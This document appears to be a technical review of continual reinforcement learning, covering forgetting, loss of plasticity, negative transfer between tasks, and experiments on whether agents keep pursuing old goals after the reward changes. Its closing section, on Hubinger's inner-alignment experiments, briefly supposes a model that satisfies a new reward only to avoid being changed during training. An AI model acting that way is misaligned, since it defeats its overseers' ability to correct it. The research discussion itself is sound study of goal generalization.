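Two theoretical papers attribute the difference in forgetting between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the behaviour each method trains toward. In the simple model of *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), supervised training on new data alone drives the share of old behaviour to zero, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can train toward a mixture that still includes it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works on the training task, while supervised fine-tuning strengthens only those the teacher demonstrates, so the amount of forgetting depends on how well the teacher matches the student. One supervised model in that study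 beat the reinforcement-learning models on a hard science benchmark.

On-policy data can also improve replay. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have the latest version of a model answer some old prompts again. They then mix the answers that earn a good reward into the new training data.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, found serious forgetting when they used reinforcement learning to train models that process images and text on a sequence of five recent tasks, including navigation, puzzles and financial charts. The usual KL penalty didn't prevent the forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn. The researchers dispute the idea that reinforcement learning is inherently resistant to forgetting. They suspect that earlier studies used old or narrow tasks, some of which the models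 may have seen in pretraining.

Luo and colleagues explain that this penalty compares the old and new policies on prompts from the current task, whereas forgetting depends on how far they diverge on earlier ones. They prove that

loss on the old task ≤ B × √(H × D / 2)

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token on the old task. For answers of up to 200 tokens, an average divergence of 0.0001 limits the loss to a tenth of the reward range. The same distinction separates kickstarting, which measures divergence where the agent is now, from behavioural cloning, which measures it where the old skill applies. Their own method stores no old data. Like EWC, it restrains selected weights, in this case those that moved most during earlier tasks, and it reduced forgetting in models of three sizes.

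## Loss of plasticity and interference from the previous task

Protecting old skills helps only if the new task needs them. Some agents learn a new task badly even when it requires none of their old skills and a fresh network learns it easily. Long training may have left the network less able to learn any new task, which researchers call loss of plasticity, or something left over from the previous task may interfere with this particular one.

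### A network that stops learning

*AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) defines a network as having lost plasticity if further training improves it less effectively than the same training would improve a freshly initialized network. Any agent that shows negative transfer fits this definition, so it doesn't show whether the cause is a general decline in the ability to learn or interference from the previous task. Varying the earlier task can help separate the two, because a general decline should depend mainly on how much the network has trained, and interference on what it trained on.

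An agent can lose plasticity even under a fixed reward, because its network still has to learn a series of slightly different problems. The agent visits different states as its policy improves, and its training targets change as its value estimates change.

*Reset & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2024) describes an early demonstration by Abbas and colleagues (2023), in which an agent repeated a sequence of tasks several times and did worse on each task over the repetitions. Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long series of tasks and found that each additional task reduced the networks' ability to learn the next.

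Researchers look for several signs of this decline inside the network.

| Sign | What it means | Why it could slow learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive units | Some units output zero for every input | Their gradient is also zero, so their weights stop changing |
| Low feature rank | The outputs of many units rise and fall together | The output layer has fewer independent features to combine |
| Weight growth | The weights get larger during training | The network tends to memorize its data |
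| Flat curvature | The loss curves in only a few directions | Gradient descent has few useful directions to move in |

Researchers measure curvature by counting how many singular values of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, are needed to exceed a given share of their total. With a 95% threshold, the count is one if the singular values are 97, 1, 1 and 1, and four if they are all 25.

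None of these signs is reliable. Maheshwari and colleagues cite work showing that the link between each proposed sign and plasticity disappears or reverses in some cases, and they say the cause remains unknown.

### From small repairs to full resets

The mildest remedies constrain the weights or change the units. L2 regularization penalizes large weights. Shrink-and-perturb scales all the weights down and adds a little noise. InFeR is meant to preserve the rank of the features, and Wasserstein regularization keeps the distribution of the weights close to that of a random network. CReLU replaces each unit with a pair, one that responds to positive inputs and one to negative inputs, so one of them is active whenever the input is nonzero.

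Partial resets give some units new random weights. ReDo resets inactive units, and continual backpropagation regularly resets the small share of units that are least useful.

A full reset replaces every weight, so the agent's performance collapses each time until it has relearned from its replay buffer. AltNet avoids this collapse by keeping two networks, one that acts while the other trains on the shared buffer. At fixed intervals, it resets the acting network and swaps the two networks' roles, so a network with fresh weights never acts before it has trained. On simulated robots, its average return over all of training was about 38% higher than with ordinary soft actor-critic (SAC) and 12% higher than with standard full resets. Two half-sized networks did nearly as well, so the gain doesn't come from extra capacity.

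The reward never changed in these tests, so the old weights held SAC back even without a conflict between goals. The replay buffer preserved the agent's knowledge through the resets, so after a change of reward, the stored steps would need relabelling with the new reward before the agent could relearn from them.

### Easy to learn first, impossible to learn second

Ahn and colleagues trained agents on three tasks from Meta-World, the collection of robot-arm tasks on which *Continual World* is based. The arm had to sweep a puck into a hole (sweep-into), then push a puck past a wall (push-wall), and finally close a window (window-close). Each task lasted 3 million steps, and the agents continued training all their weights when the task changed. The objects and layouts changed along with the reward.

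SAC and PPO both learn push-wall and window-close well from scratch. When trained on push-wall after sweep-into, both failed completely. They did much better on window-close, the third task, although they recovered by different amounts.

The networks that failed had many inactive units and a low feature rank, which suggest lost plasticity, but the curvature measure and the size of the weight changes suggested that the networks were healthy. Ahn and colleagues then tried ReDo, InFeR, CReLU and Wasserstein regularization. With each, success on push-wall stayed far below that of an agent trained from scratch.

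One argument against a general loss of plasticity is that the agents learned the third task, window-close, after failing the second, push-wall. This is a good argument against permanent damage, but a weak one against temporary or partial damage. Window-close may be easy enough for an impaired network to learn, or 3 million steps of failing at push-wall may have undone whatever was blocking the agent. Training on window-close directly after sweep-into would help distinguish these possibilities.

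Push-wall may also be unusually hard to learn after training on any earlier task. In *Continual World*, SAC agents already trained on push-wall had trouble relearning it under the standard procedure, even though the old and new goals were the same.

### Which task came before

To see how common the problem is, Ahn and colleagues chose 24 tasks that SAC learns well from scratch within 3 million steps and sorted them into eight groups by name, such as Push, Door and Window. They tested 39 combinations of a first and a second group, with ten random seeds and two algorithms, for a total of 780 runs. In each run, they drew one task at random from each of the two groups, trained an agent on the first task and fine-tuned it on the second. They then calculated the fine-tuned agent's success rate minus that of an agent trained from scratch on the second task.

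PPO generally suffered more than SAC. With SAC, the pattern depended on the tasks and their order:

- Tasks in the Plate group, where the arm slides a plate, rarely caused or suffered negative transfer.
- Push tasks did little harm to whatever followed, but agents often learned them badly after other tasks.
- Sweep tasks both caused negative transfer and suffered from it.

Seven tasks from another collection, the DeepMind Control Suite, gave similar results. For example, learning to keep a simulated fish upright rarely harmed SAC's learning of the next task, but agents often had trouble learning the fish task when it came second.

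In a later conference version, *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2025) report that methods designed to increase positive transfer don't solve the problem either, and they extend their tests to Atari games.

Ahn and colleagues used the results on pairs to build two sequences of eight tasks, an "easy" one from pairs without negative transfer and a "hard" one that included six pairs with it. A third sequence had eight tasks in random order. The table shows the average difference in success rate compared with training from scratch. "Cloning" means ClonEx-SAC in the SAC columns and behavioural cloning alone in the PPO columns.

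| Method | SAC: easy | SAC: hard | SAC: random | PPO: easy | PPO: hard | PPO: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.19 | −0.38 | −0.62 | −0.43 |
| Cloning | −0.06 | −0.51 | −0.28 | −0.43 | −0.61 | −0.44 |
| Cloning and CReLU | −0.20 | −0.56 | −0.21 | −0.33 | −0.61 | −0.28 |
| Cloning and InFeR | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.23 | −0.08 | −0.46 | −0.29 |
| Reset and Distill | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

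The amount of training can't explain why SAC loses 0.10 on the easy sequence and 0.50 on the hard one, because it is the same in both. Part of the difference arises because Ahn and colleagues chose the hard pairs from those that had already shown harm. The random sequence gives a better idea of the usual loss.

Forgetting doesn't explain these losses. With SAC, cloning reduced forgetting to 0.04 or less on all three sequences, but transfer stayed about as bad as before. For PPO on the easy sequence, adding InFeR removed most of the loss, so an ordinary loss of plasticity may explain part of it.

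### What resetting repairs

Reset and Distill, the method in the last row, discards the actor and critic after every task and learns the next one from random weights. A separate actor stores the skills. After each task it learns to imitate the expert that has just finished training, while a small set of stored examples keeps it close to the earlier experts. With π as the policy of this storage network, it minimizes

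L = Σ D(π_new ‖ π) + Σ D(π ‖ π_old)

where D is the KL divergence, the first sum runs over states from the latest task, and the second runs over stored states from earlier tasks. The storage network never helps the agent learn a new task.

Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the method therefore can't outperform training from scratch. Its success is evidence that earlier training obstructs learning on the new task, not that the agent is reusing skills it learned before.

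In a further test on the three-task sequence, Ahn and colleagues reset the learning network before push-wall, but fed it features from a second network that stored the earlier skills. The reset network still struggled with these features, but learned the task without them. Something in the old features was therefore enough to impair learning, at least for SAC on this sequence. A loss of plasticity in the learning network can't be responsible, because its weights were new.

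That result is consistent with interference from the old goal, but the features may have been too large, too uninformative or too unsuited to the new objects. Features from a network with random weights would be a useful control, because if they did as much harm, the old goal would not be the cause.

### Causes that don't involve a goal

If the damage to learning depends on which task came earlier, the network may still favour whatever achieved the old goal. But different tasks also leave an agent with different policy randomness, value estimate sizes and movement habits, which limit what it experiences next. Any of these differences could also explain the dependence.

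In continuous control, PPO usually draws each action at random from a normal distribution. The network sets the mean μ, and the standard deviation σ controls exploration. For example, the old task might leave μ at −0.5, while the new one rewards only actions above 0.5.

| σ | Chance that one action earns the reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | Less than 1 in 10²² |

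The standard deviation σ determines how hard it is for the agent to move away from the mean action μ that it learned under the old goal. An agent with σ = 1 would soon find the new reward, while one with σ = 0.1 would appear permanently stuck in its old behaviour. A task that requires precise movements is likely to push σ lower than one that tolerates imprecise ones, so the damage would vary with the earlier task even if both earlier goals conflicted equally with the new one.

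### The standard deviation of PPO's policy

In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) show that a small σ also makes the policy harder to train. For a single action a, the logarithm of its probability density is

log π(a|s) = −(a − μ)²/(2σ²) − log σ + constant

For a Gaussian policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the derivative of the log-probability of an action a with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ². Since a − μ is typically about as large as σ, the gradient is about 1/σ. The second derivative is −1/σ². Grieco and colleagues extend this argument to PPO's full objective. They prove, under fairly mild conditions, that as σ shrinks, the expected gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ and the sharpness (the largest curvature of the loss) at least in proportion to 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the gradient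 grows about tenfold and the sharpness a hundredfold. The largest stable learning rate for plain gradient descent is inversely proportional to the sharpness, so it shrinks a hundredfold.

They also prove that the number of directions with substantial curvature falls, in the limit, to at most the number of action dimensions times the batch size. This would explain flat curvature, but the bound is often too high to matter. In their robot-arm experiment, it is about 172,000 directions, which may exceed the number of weights in the policy network.

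Grieco and colleagues tested the role of σ using an experiment from Dohare and colleagues, in which an ant robot learns to walk while the friction of the ground changes every 2 million steps and the reward function stays the same. Ordinary PPO's performance eventually collapses in this test, but L2 regularization prevents this, either alone or with continual backpropagation. Over 100 seeds, Grieco and colleagues found that σ shrank as PPO's reward collapsed, and that both remedies kept σ higher.

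They then ran PPO without the remedies but set σ to the values recorded under L2 regularization. The results were comparable to those with the regularization. In another run, they let σ shrink as usual but lowered the learning rate in proportion to σ². The smaller steps prevented the collapse but did not restore the policy's ability to adapt, and the reward levelled off slightly above 2,000, against about 4,000 for the successful methods.

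Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ alone can fully explain why these remedies work. This is a strong claim given that they tested only one robot and one kind of change, but forcing σ to follow a preset schedule does show that it was a cause of the failure there, not just a result of it.

Grieco and colleagues tested transfer more directly on a robot arm. They trained agents to reach target positions, then locked the arm's first joint, which again changed the dynamics but not the reward. After 5,000 iterations of pretraining, agents whose σ was reset to 1 solved the altered task within 100 iterations and clearly outperformed agents that kept their small σ. The reset changes one setting and adds no information about the new task, so the policy network probably still held much of what the arm needed. Confirming this would require a comparison with agents trained from scratch on the locked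 arm. On a real arm, the reset policy also came closer to its targets, but that comparison used only one training run per method.

On push-wall, Ahn and colleagues kept PPO's σ between 0.5 and 1.5, so it couldn't collapse, but PPO's performance still suffered more than SAC's. By the formulas above, a fall in σ from 1.5 to 0.5 would make the gradient about three times as large and the curvature about nine times as large, far from the extremes in the ant experiment. SAC had a safeguard too, since it automatically raised its bonus for randomness when the policy became too predictable. PPO also normalized its value estimates, which makes a mismatch in scale less likely.

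These settings count against the simplest versions of two explanations, but don't rule them out. For example, if the old task has pushed μ far beyond the range of allowed actions, the robot will carry out nearly the same extreme action every time, even with σ at 0.5. Narrow data is also still a possible explanation, particularly for PPO, because it is on-policy. An arm that keeps returning to where the hole used to be may rarely push the puck towards its new target.

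### Changing the task gradually

Most experiments switch tasks all at once. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* by Liu and Mou (2026) tests whether this abruptness does harm. They trained networks to memorize random labels for images of handwritten digits, then repeatedly replaced the labels with new random ones. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 100% to chance after about 50 tasks. In a test of different step sizes, accuracy stayed near perfect when the labels blended from one set to the next in steps of 2%, but larger steps preserved less of it.

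Tasks with random labels have no shared goal and no meaningful conflict between their goals, so this loss of plasticity must come from the training procedure. Liu and Mou explain that after an abrupt change, the old weights may lie near a poor solution to the new task, while under small changes the weights can follow a good solution as it moves. Their proof assumes that each new loss function is a slightly transformed copy of the last.

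They studied only supervised learning. A gradual change of reward doesn't necessarily change the best policy gradually. Suppose the reward is 1 − α at the right end of the corridor and α at the left end. The best policy stays the same as α rises from 0 to 0.44, but between 0.45 and 0.56 the best action reverses in all three states. An agent that explores would at least have found the new reward before the old one disappeared, but it would still have to reverse its behaviour within a small part of the transition.

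### Storing many policies for one task

The state of the final policy may also matter more for transfer than the goal it was trained for. In *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, Lillo and Cheney (2026) use PPO to learn a task, then make many small random changes to the policy's weights and store around 256 variants that are still competent but behave differently. When a new task arrives, their method, TeLAPA, picks a varied set of stored policies, trains each briefly on the new task and continues with one that adapts well.

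They tested it on a sequence of small grid worlds, and the agent later revisited each one. The layouts, objects and goals all changed between tasks.

| Method | Average success rate | Steps to reach a good level |
|---|---|---|
| Scratch | 0.37 | 7.75 million |
| One stored policy per task, used only on revisits | 0.53 | 5.49 million |
| Fine-tuning | 0.59 | 6.55 million |
| Shrink-and-perturb | 0.59 | 6.30 million |
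| TeLAPA | 0.71 | 3.35 million |

Plain fine-tuning beat training from scratch here, and adding shrink-and-perturb barely improved it. This suggests that a general loss of plasticity wasn't the main limit.

Lillo and Cheney found that in 35.5% of the pairs of old and new tasks, the best policy for the old task was a worse starting point for the new one than another policy nearly as good at the old task. These policies all served the same goal, so the goal alone doesn't determine how well a policy transfers. The 35.5% is probably an overestimate, because they compare one policy with the best of a group that includes it. The difference can therefore never be negative, and chance variation in the scores will sometimes make it positive.

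### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A test of the remaining explanations would have to keep the robot, its surroundings and its observations the same, and could use the simulated cheetah. One group of agents could first be trained to run forward and another to hop on the spot, for the same number of steps and with rewards of similar size. Both groups would then be rewarded for running backward. The experimenter would change one thing at a time when this target reward begins, and make the same change to the baseline agents trained from scratch where it applies.

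| Change at the switch | Explanation supported if it removes the loss |
|---|---|
| Reset σ, or the bonus for randomness, to its starting value | The policy had become too deterministic |
| Rescale the critic's estimates to the size of the new returns | The old values had the wrong scale |
| Add varied experience, labelled with the target reward | The old policy collected data that were too narrow |
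| Reset inactive units | The network had lost plasticity in general |

If all four changes together still left the forward runners slower than the scratch baseline, but not the hoppers, the likely cause would be the conflict between running forward and backward. If the changes made the forward runners faster than the baseline, their running skill was already reusable before the changes. The 780 runs can't show which explanation is right, because the objects changed with the reward and Ahn and colleagues never varied the data, the scale of the values, or σ separately.

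## Whether an earlier goal persists after the reward changes

An agent can learn a target reward quickly and still tend to pursue the goal it learned under the source reward. Its learning curve won't show this if the two goals never conflict during training. To test for it, an experimenter has to put the trained agent in a situation where the two goals call for different actions and see which one it follows.

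### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known evidence that an agent can keep its skills while pursuing a goal other than the rewarded one comes from an experiment in which the reward never changed. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on computer-generated levels in which the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random places and tested the agents without further training. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but generally ignored the coin on their way to the end.

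An agent that ignores the coin can still pick it up by accident. In the replication *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the paper suggests the trained agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a better control, in which the coin is invisible. Averaged over ten training runs, the agents earned almost the same reward whether or not they could see the coin.

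Getting the coin and going right earned the same reward on the training levels, but when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of them, agents ran past it much less often. Those agents saw moved coins throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it would be to redirect an agent that had already learned to run right. Nobody fine-tuned such an agent and compared it with a baseline trained from scratch.

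*Goal Misgeneralization* defines a model as capable of a task if it can learn to do the task well with much less tuning than learning from scratch would take. By that definition, watching the agent run past the coin shows that it is good at reaching the end of the level, but not that it is capable of fetching coins.

Langosco and colleagues also looked for the goal in the agent's actor and critic separately. Using 950 images from the game, they found that the critic gave high values to the end of the level and that a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stopped there or come back, but the actor kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. It had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the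 wall. If the reward changed, training would have to correct two different errors. "The agent's goal" is therefore a summary of its behaviour here, and Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate that the network learned to search internally for ways to achieve an objective.

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes an experiment in which an agent eventually abandoned a mistaken goal. The agent got a reward for chopping down trees in a small grid world, where trees grew back faster if more were left standing. It learned continuously, and the world never reset. At first, the better it chopped, the more reward it earned. It then became good enough to destroy all the trees in most copies of the world, earned almost no reward for a long period, and eventually learned to leave some standing. Further training redirected the agent, but the old behaviour delayed this by removing the trees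 it needed to learn from.

### Agents trained on two goals in turn

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, directly tested what agents pursue after their goal has changed. The agents move around 8-by-8 mazes, which they see as images. Each maze contains an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a blue diamond. Reaching it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives a reward of −0.1. Brown and Young used PPO to train 12 agents for 3 million steps, each on a different object. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different second object, which gave 108 agents including the original 12. They trained another 190 agents in mazes that also contained a distractor, an object with no effect on the reward.

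Brown and Young measured what the agents had come to seek by putting two objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first, if either. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, which included a colour and two shapes that had never been goals.

The agents had trained to reach one object at a time, so nothing required them to have consistent preferences between two. Brown and Young checked for consistency with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. Each object gets a score V, and the predicted probability of choosing A over B is

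P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents therefore ranked objects fairly consistently, even in combinations they had never seen.

The second stage of training did not erase the first. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still had strong preferences for blue objects and diamonds, which an agent trained only on the red cross lacked. The same pattern held across the two-stage agents. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. (This may depend on the objects. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.)

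An old preference could also prevent a new one from forming. When an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. It could already reach the new goal by heading for red things, so it had less need to learn about crosses. Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could therefore change the final preferences substantially.

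In Brown and Young's experiments, performance often dropped when the goal changed, but it recovered rapidly. In some cases it didn't drop, because the new goal had a feature the agent already sought. This suggests the agents reused their ability to navigate a maze, though Brown and Young didn't measure forward transfer against agents trained from scratch.

The maze agents' preference for blue diamonds survived 3 million steps without any blue diamonds, whereas fine-tuning in the NetHack experiments erased behaviour that the agent had stopped practising. The preference may have survived because the maze agents still had to approach an object, and so kept practising most of the behaviour.

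In the pipelines that Brown and Young used to show persistence, the old goal disappeared from the maze when the reward changed, so the agents could never go to a blue diamond and get no reward. The experiment shows that agents can learn a second goal without losing the first, but not that they would keep pursuing the first after reaching it and getting no reward.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

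Brown and Young also propose latent policy gradients, a method for predicting an agent's preferences from the list of goals it trained on. The method replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change those numbers.

The method describes each object by its features φ, which are a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and zeros elsewhere. The object's value is

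v = φ · Sw

where S is a table of fitted numbers, the same for every agent, that controls how easily agents learn each feature and how much learning about one feature affects another. If the maze contains only the goal, the predicted probability of reaching it is p = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). The simulation then adjusts w in small steps to increase

J = p + τh(p)

where h is the entropy of the outcome and τ sets its weight. Without the entropy term, the value would keep rising forever. With it, the value stops at 1/τ. The second stage starts from the values of w that the first stage produced.

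When training raises the goal's value by some amount, another object's value changes by that amount multiplied by

(φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ)

where φ′ describes the other object. This ratio measures how similar the two objects are, as far as the agent's learning is concerned.

With the numbers Brown and Young fitted to all their agents, 1/τ is 1.43 and a blue diamond starts with a value of −1.57. The first stage must therefore raise it by 3.00. The relevant entries of SSᵀ are 4.838 for blue, 3.500 for diamond and 0.250 for the link between them. Blue's share of the increase is (4.838 + 0.250)/8.838, or 58%, and diamond's is 42%. Crosses lose 0.31 because their links with blue and diamond are negative.

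The second stage raises the value of the red cross from −1.74 to 1.43. Two thirds of this increase comes from the cross shape and one third from red. The value of blue falls by only 0.15 and that of diamond by 0.11. The table gives the values at each point, with an agent trained only on the red cross for comparison.

| | Blue | Diamond | Red | Cross | Blue diamond | Red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
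| Before training | −0.92 | −0.65 | −1.11 | −0.27 | −1.57 | −1.38 |
| After the blue diamond | 0.81 | 0.62 | −1.16 | −0.58 | 1.43 | −1.74 |
| After the red cross | 0.66 | 0.51 | −0.12 | 1.55 | 1.17 | 1.43 |
| Red cross only | −1.05 | −0.75 | −0.19 | 1.63 | −1.80 | 1.43 |

In a maze with both objects, the probability of choosing each object is proportional to its eᵛ, and the probability of reaching neither is proportional to 1. The two-stage agent should go to the red cross 50% of the time and to the blue diamond 38% of the time. The agent trained only on the red cross should go to the red cross 78% of the time and to the blue diamond 3% of the time.

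The same calculation shows how a shared feature interferes with learning a new goal. After the agent trains on a red diamond and then a red cross, red has a value of 1.15 but cross only 0.28, compared with 1.63 for the agent trained on the red cross alone. The red diamond ends with a higher value than the red cross (1.86 versus 1.43), so the model predicts that this agent would choose its old goal over its current one.

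The method also predicts less persistence when the old goal stays in the maze. If the second stage includes a blue diamond that gives no reward, each step of the simulation lowers the diamond's value as well as raising the cross's. The predicted chance of choosing the blue diamond afterwards falls from 38% to about 5%. If this is right, most of the persistence in this example comes from the agent never learning that the old goal no longer gives a reward.

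To test the method, Brown and Young compared it with a version that ignores the order of the stages and another that uses only the last goal. They measured the average KL divergence between the predicted and observed choices, so lower numbers are better.

| Prediction method | Held-out training histories | Two-stage agents, fitted only on one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
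| Ignoring the order | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Last goal only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Predictions that used only the last goal were clearly worse, which is good evidence that earlier goals matter. Including the order of the goals made little difference on the held-out histories, where the gap of 0.002 is smaller than the standard errors. It helped more in the harder test, where the method predicted the effects of two training stages from agents trained on only one.

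The method correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often for 87.71% of pairs in the data used to fit it, again excluding near-ties. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowers this figure to 79.03%. The method has 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, and its average divergence on the same data was 0.151. A model with separate feature values for every agent, fitted directly to that agent's choices, reached 0.125, and one with a separate value for every object reached 0.092. The assumption that colour and shape values are additive therefore accounts for only about 0.03 of the error. Most of the error would remain in any model that gives each object a single value for each agent.

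Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed and tested one algorithm in one kind of maze. The ten numbers also describe only an agent's behaviour, and could predict its choices equally well whether the network stored its goals separately or had learned many reactions to colours and shapes.

### Transplanting a goal in Craftax

The post *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* looks inside an agent's network for something that could be changed to give the agent a different goal. The agent is a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained with PPO for 1 billion steps to complete a range of achievements in Craftax, a Minecraft-like game similar to Crafter.

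The first approach was to look for the current goal in the network's activity. Linear probes, simple models trained to read information from that activity, could predict what the agent would do next, such as which item it would gather. But probes trained only on the raw observation did about as well, so the probes revealed no extra information about the agent's goal in the network's activity. Pushing the activity in the directions the probes found also didn't make the agent pursue other goals. The post does, however, cite earlier work in which editing an internal representation of a maze-solving agent changed its behaviour.

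The second approach had more success. It changed only the reward, leaving the game and the agent's observations as they were:

1. Fine-tune the agent on a new reward for 50 million steps, with a heavy penalty on the absolute change in each weight.
2. Rank the weights by how much they changed.
3. Copy the most-changed weights into the original agent, starting with a tiny share and increasing it.
4. Measure the original agent's return on the new reward over 1,000 episodes.

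The experiment used twelve new rewards.

| The agent gets a reward only for | What it needs first | Part of the original reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Killing cows, snails, zombies or skeletons (four rewards) | Nothing, though weapons help | Yes, the first time |
| Making torches or arrows (two rewards) | Wood, and coal or stone, at a crafting table | Yes, the first time |
| Gathering wood | Nothing | Yes, the first time |
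| Gathering stone | A wood pickaxe | Yes, the first time |
| Gathering coal or iron (two rewards) | A stone pickaxe | Yes, the first time |
| Placing stone on water or lava (two rewards) | Stone, and a route to the water or lava | Not listed, but useful for getting around |

Copying 500 to 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the network) was enough for the original agent to match the fully fine-tuned agents on these rewards. The post plots the returns for each reward on a scale where the original agent scores 0, so the curves show how much of the improvement came with the copied weights, but not how good the original agent already was at each task.

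Changing no more than 1% of the weights redirected the agent, which is some of the clearest evidence that an agent can reuse its skills under a new reward. The other weights came from the original agent, so its ability to survive, navigate and make tools must have come largely from its original training. The amount of skill it reused depends on the new reward, since killing a cow takes much less preparation than mining iron.

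The small number of changed weights is weaker evidence that the network stores its goal in a small set of weights, because the penalty on absolute changes itself encourages training to alter a few weights and leave the rest almost unchanged. Fine-tuning five times on the same reward changed many of the same weights, whereas random selection would produce almost no overlap. But the weights that changed most also overlapped heavily between different rewards, so some weights may change easily whatever the reward. The overlap between unrelated rewards would be a better baseline than chance.

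An agent given the copied weights for two rewards at once mostly pursued both. If the network had a single slot for its current goal, the second set of weights would probably replace the first or interfere with it. The post's interpretation is that the agent has goal-specific reflexes and that fine-tuning strengthens some of them. For example, the weights for gathering coal might just strengthen whatever the agent already does when it sees coal.

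That interpretation also limits which goals one could transplant. Ten of the twelve rewards were for things the agent had already earned some reward for doing, and the other two were for actions it had reasons to take. The experiment doesn't show that a few weights could redirect the agent towards something it had never had a reason to do. It also measured only success on the new reward, so the agent may have continued to pursue its original achievements.

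### Letting the agent see its reward

Evan Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* proposes several tests of what trained agents pursue. One is to train an agent in an environment where several simple goals would explain the reward equally well, then test it in one where those goals diverge. The CoinRun experiment follows this design.

Another proposal deals more directly with a change of reward. The experimenter includes the previous step's reward in the agent's observations, then alters the displayed reward after training and checks whether the agent's behaviour follows it. As controls, one agent never sees its reward, and another sees in advance the reward each action would bring. The agents need some form of memory to track reward over several steps.

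Hubinger distinguishes a goal that training has stored in the agent's weights from one that the agent looks up in its environment. We would expect different results in the two cases.

| Where the goal comes from | Performance on the original reward | Performance on the displayed reward |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Still good, or poor | Poor |
| The observation | Poor | Good, without further training |

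An agent in the second row could redirect its skills to a new reward without changing any weights. The skills of an agent in the first row might be just as reusable, because fine-tuning could still easily change a goal stored in the weights, as it did in Craftax. If an agent failed to follow the displayed reward, that would therefore show that its old goal persists, but not that its skills are tied to that goal.

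*Goal Misgeneralization* reports a similar test, in which the partner changed rather than the reward. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it could see its past rewards. It had learned to do this by following an expert partner. When the experimenters replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and collecting negative rewards. The rewards it saw were genuine, so it had the information it needed to detect its mistake, but training with a reliable partner had given it little incentive to use that information.

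Even if an agent followed the displayed reward, it could have more than one reason for doing so. Hubinger distinguishes a model whose goal is whatever it finds described in the world from one that satisfies that description only as a means to another end, such as avoiding changes to itself during training. Both would switch to the new reward, so this experiment can't tell them apart.
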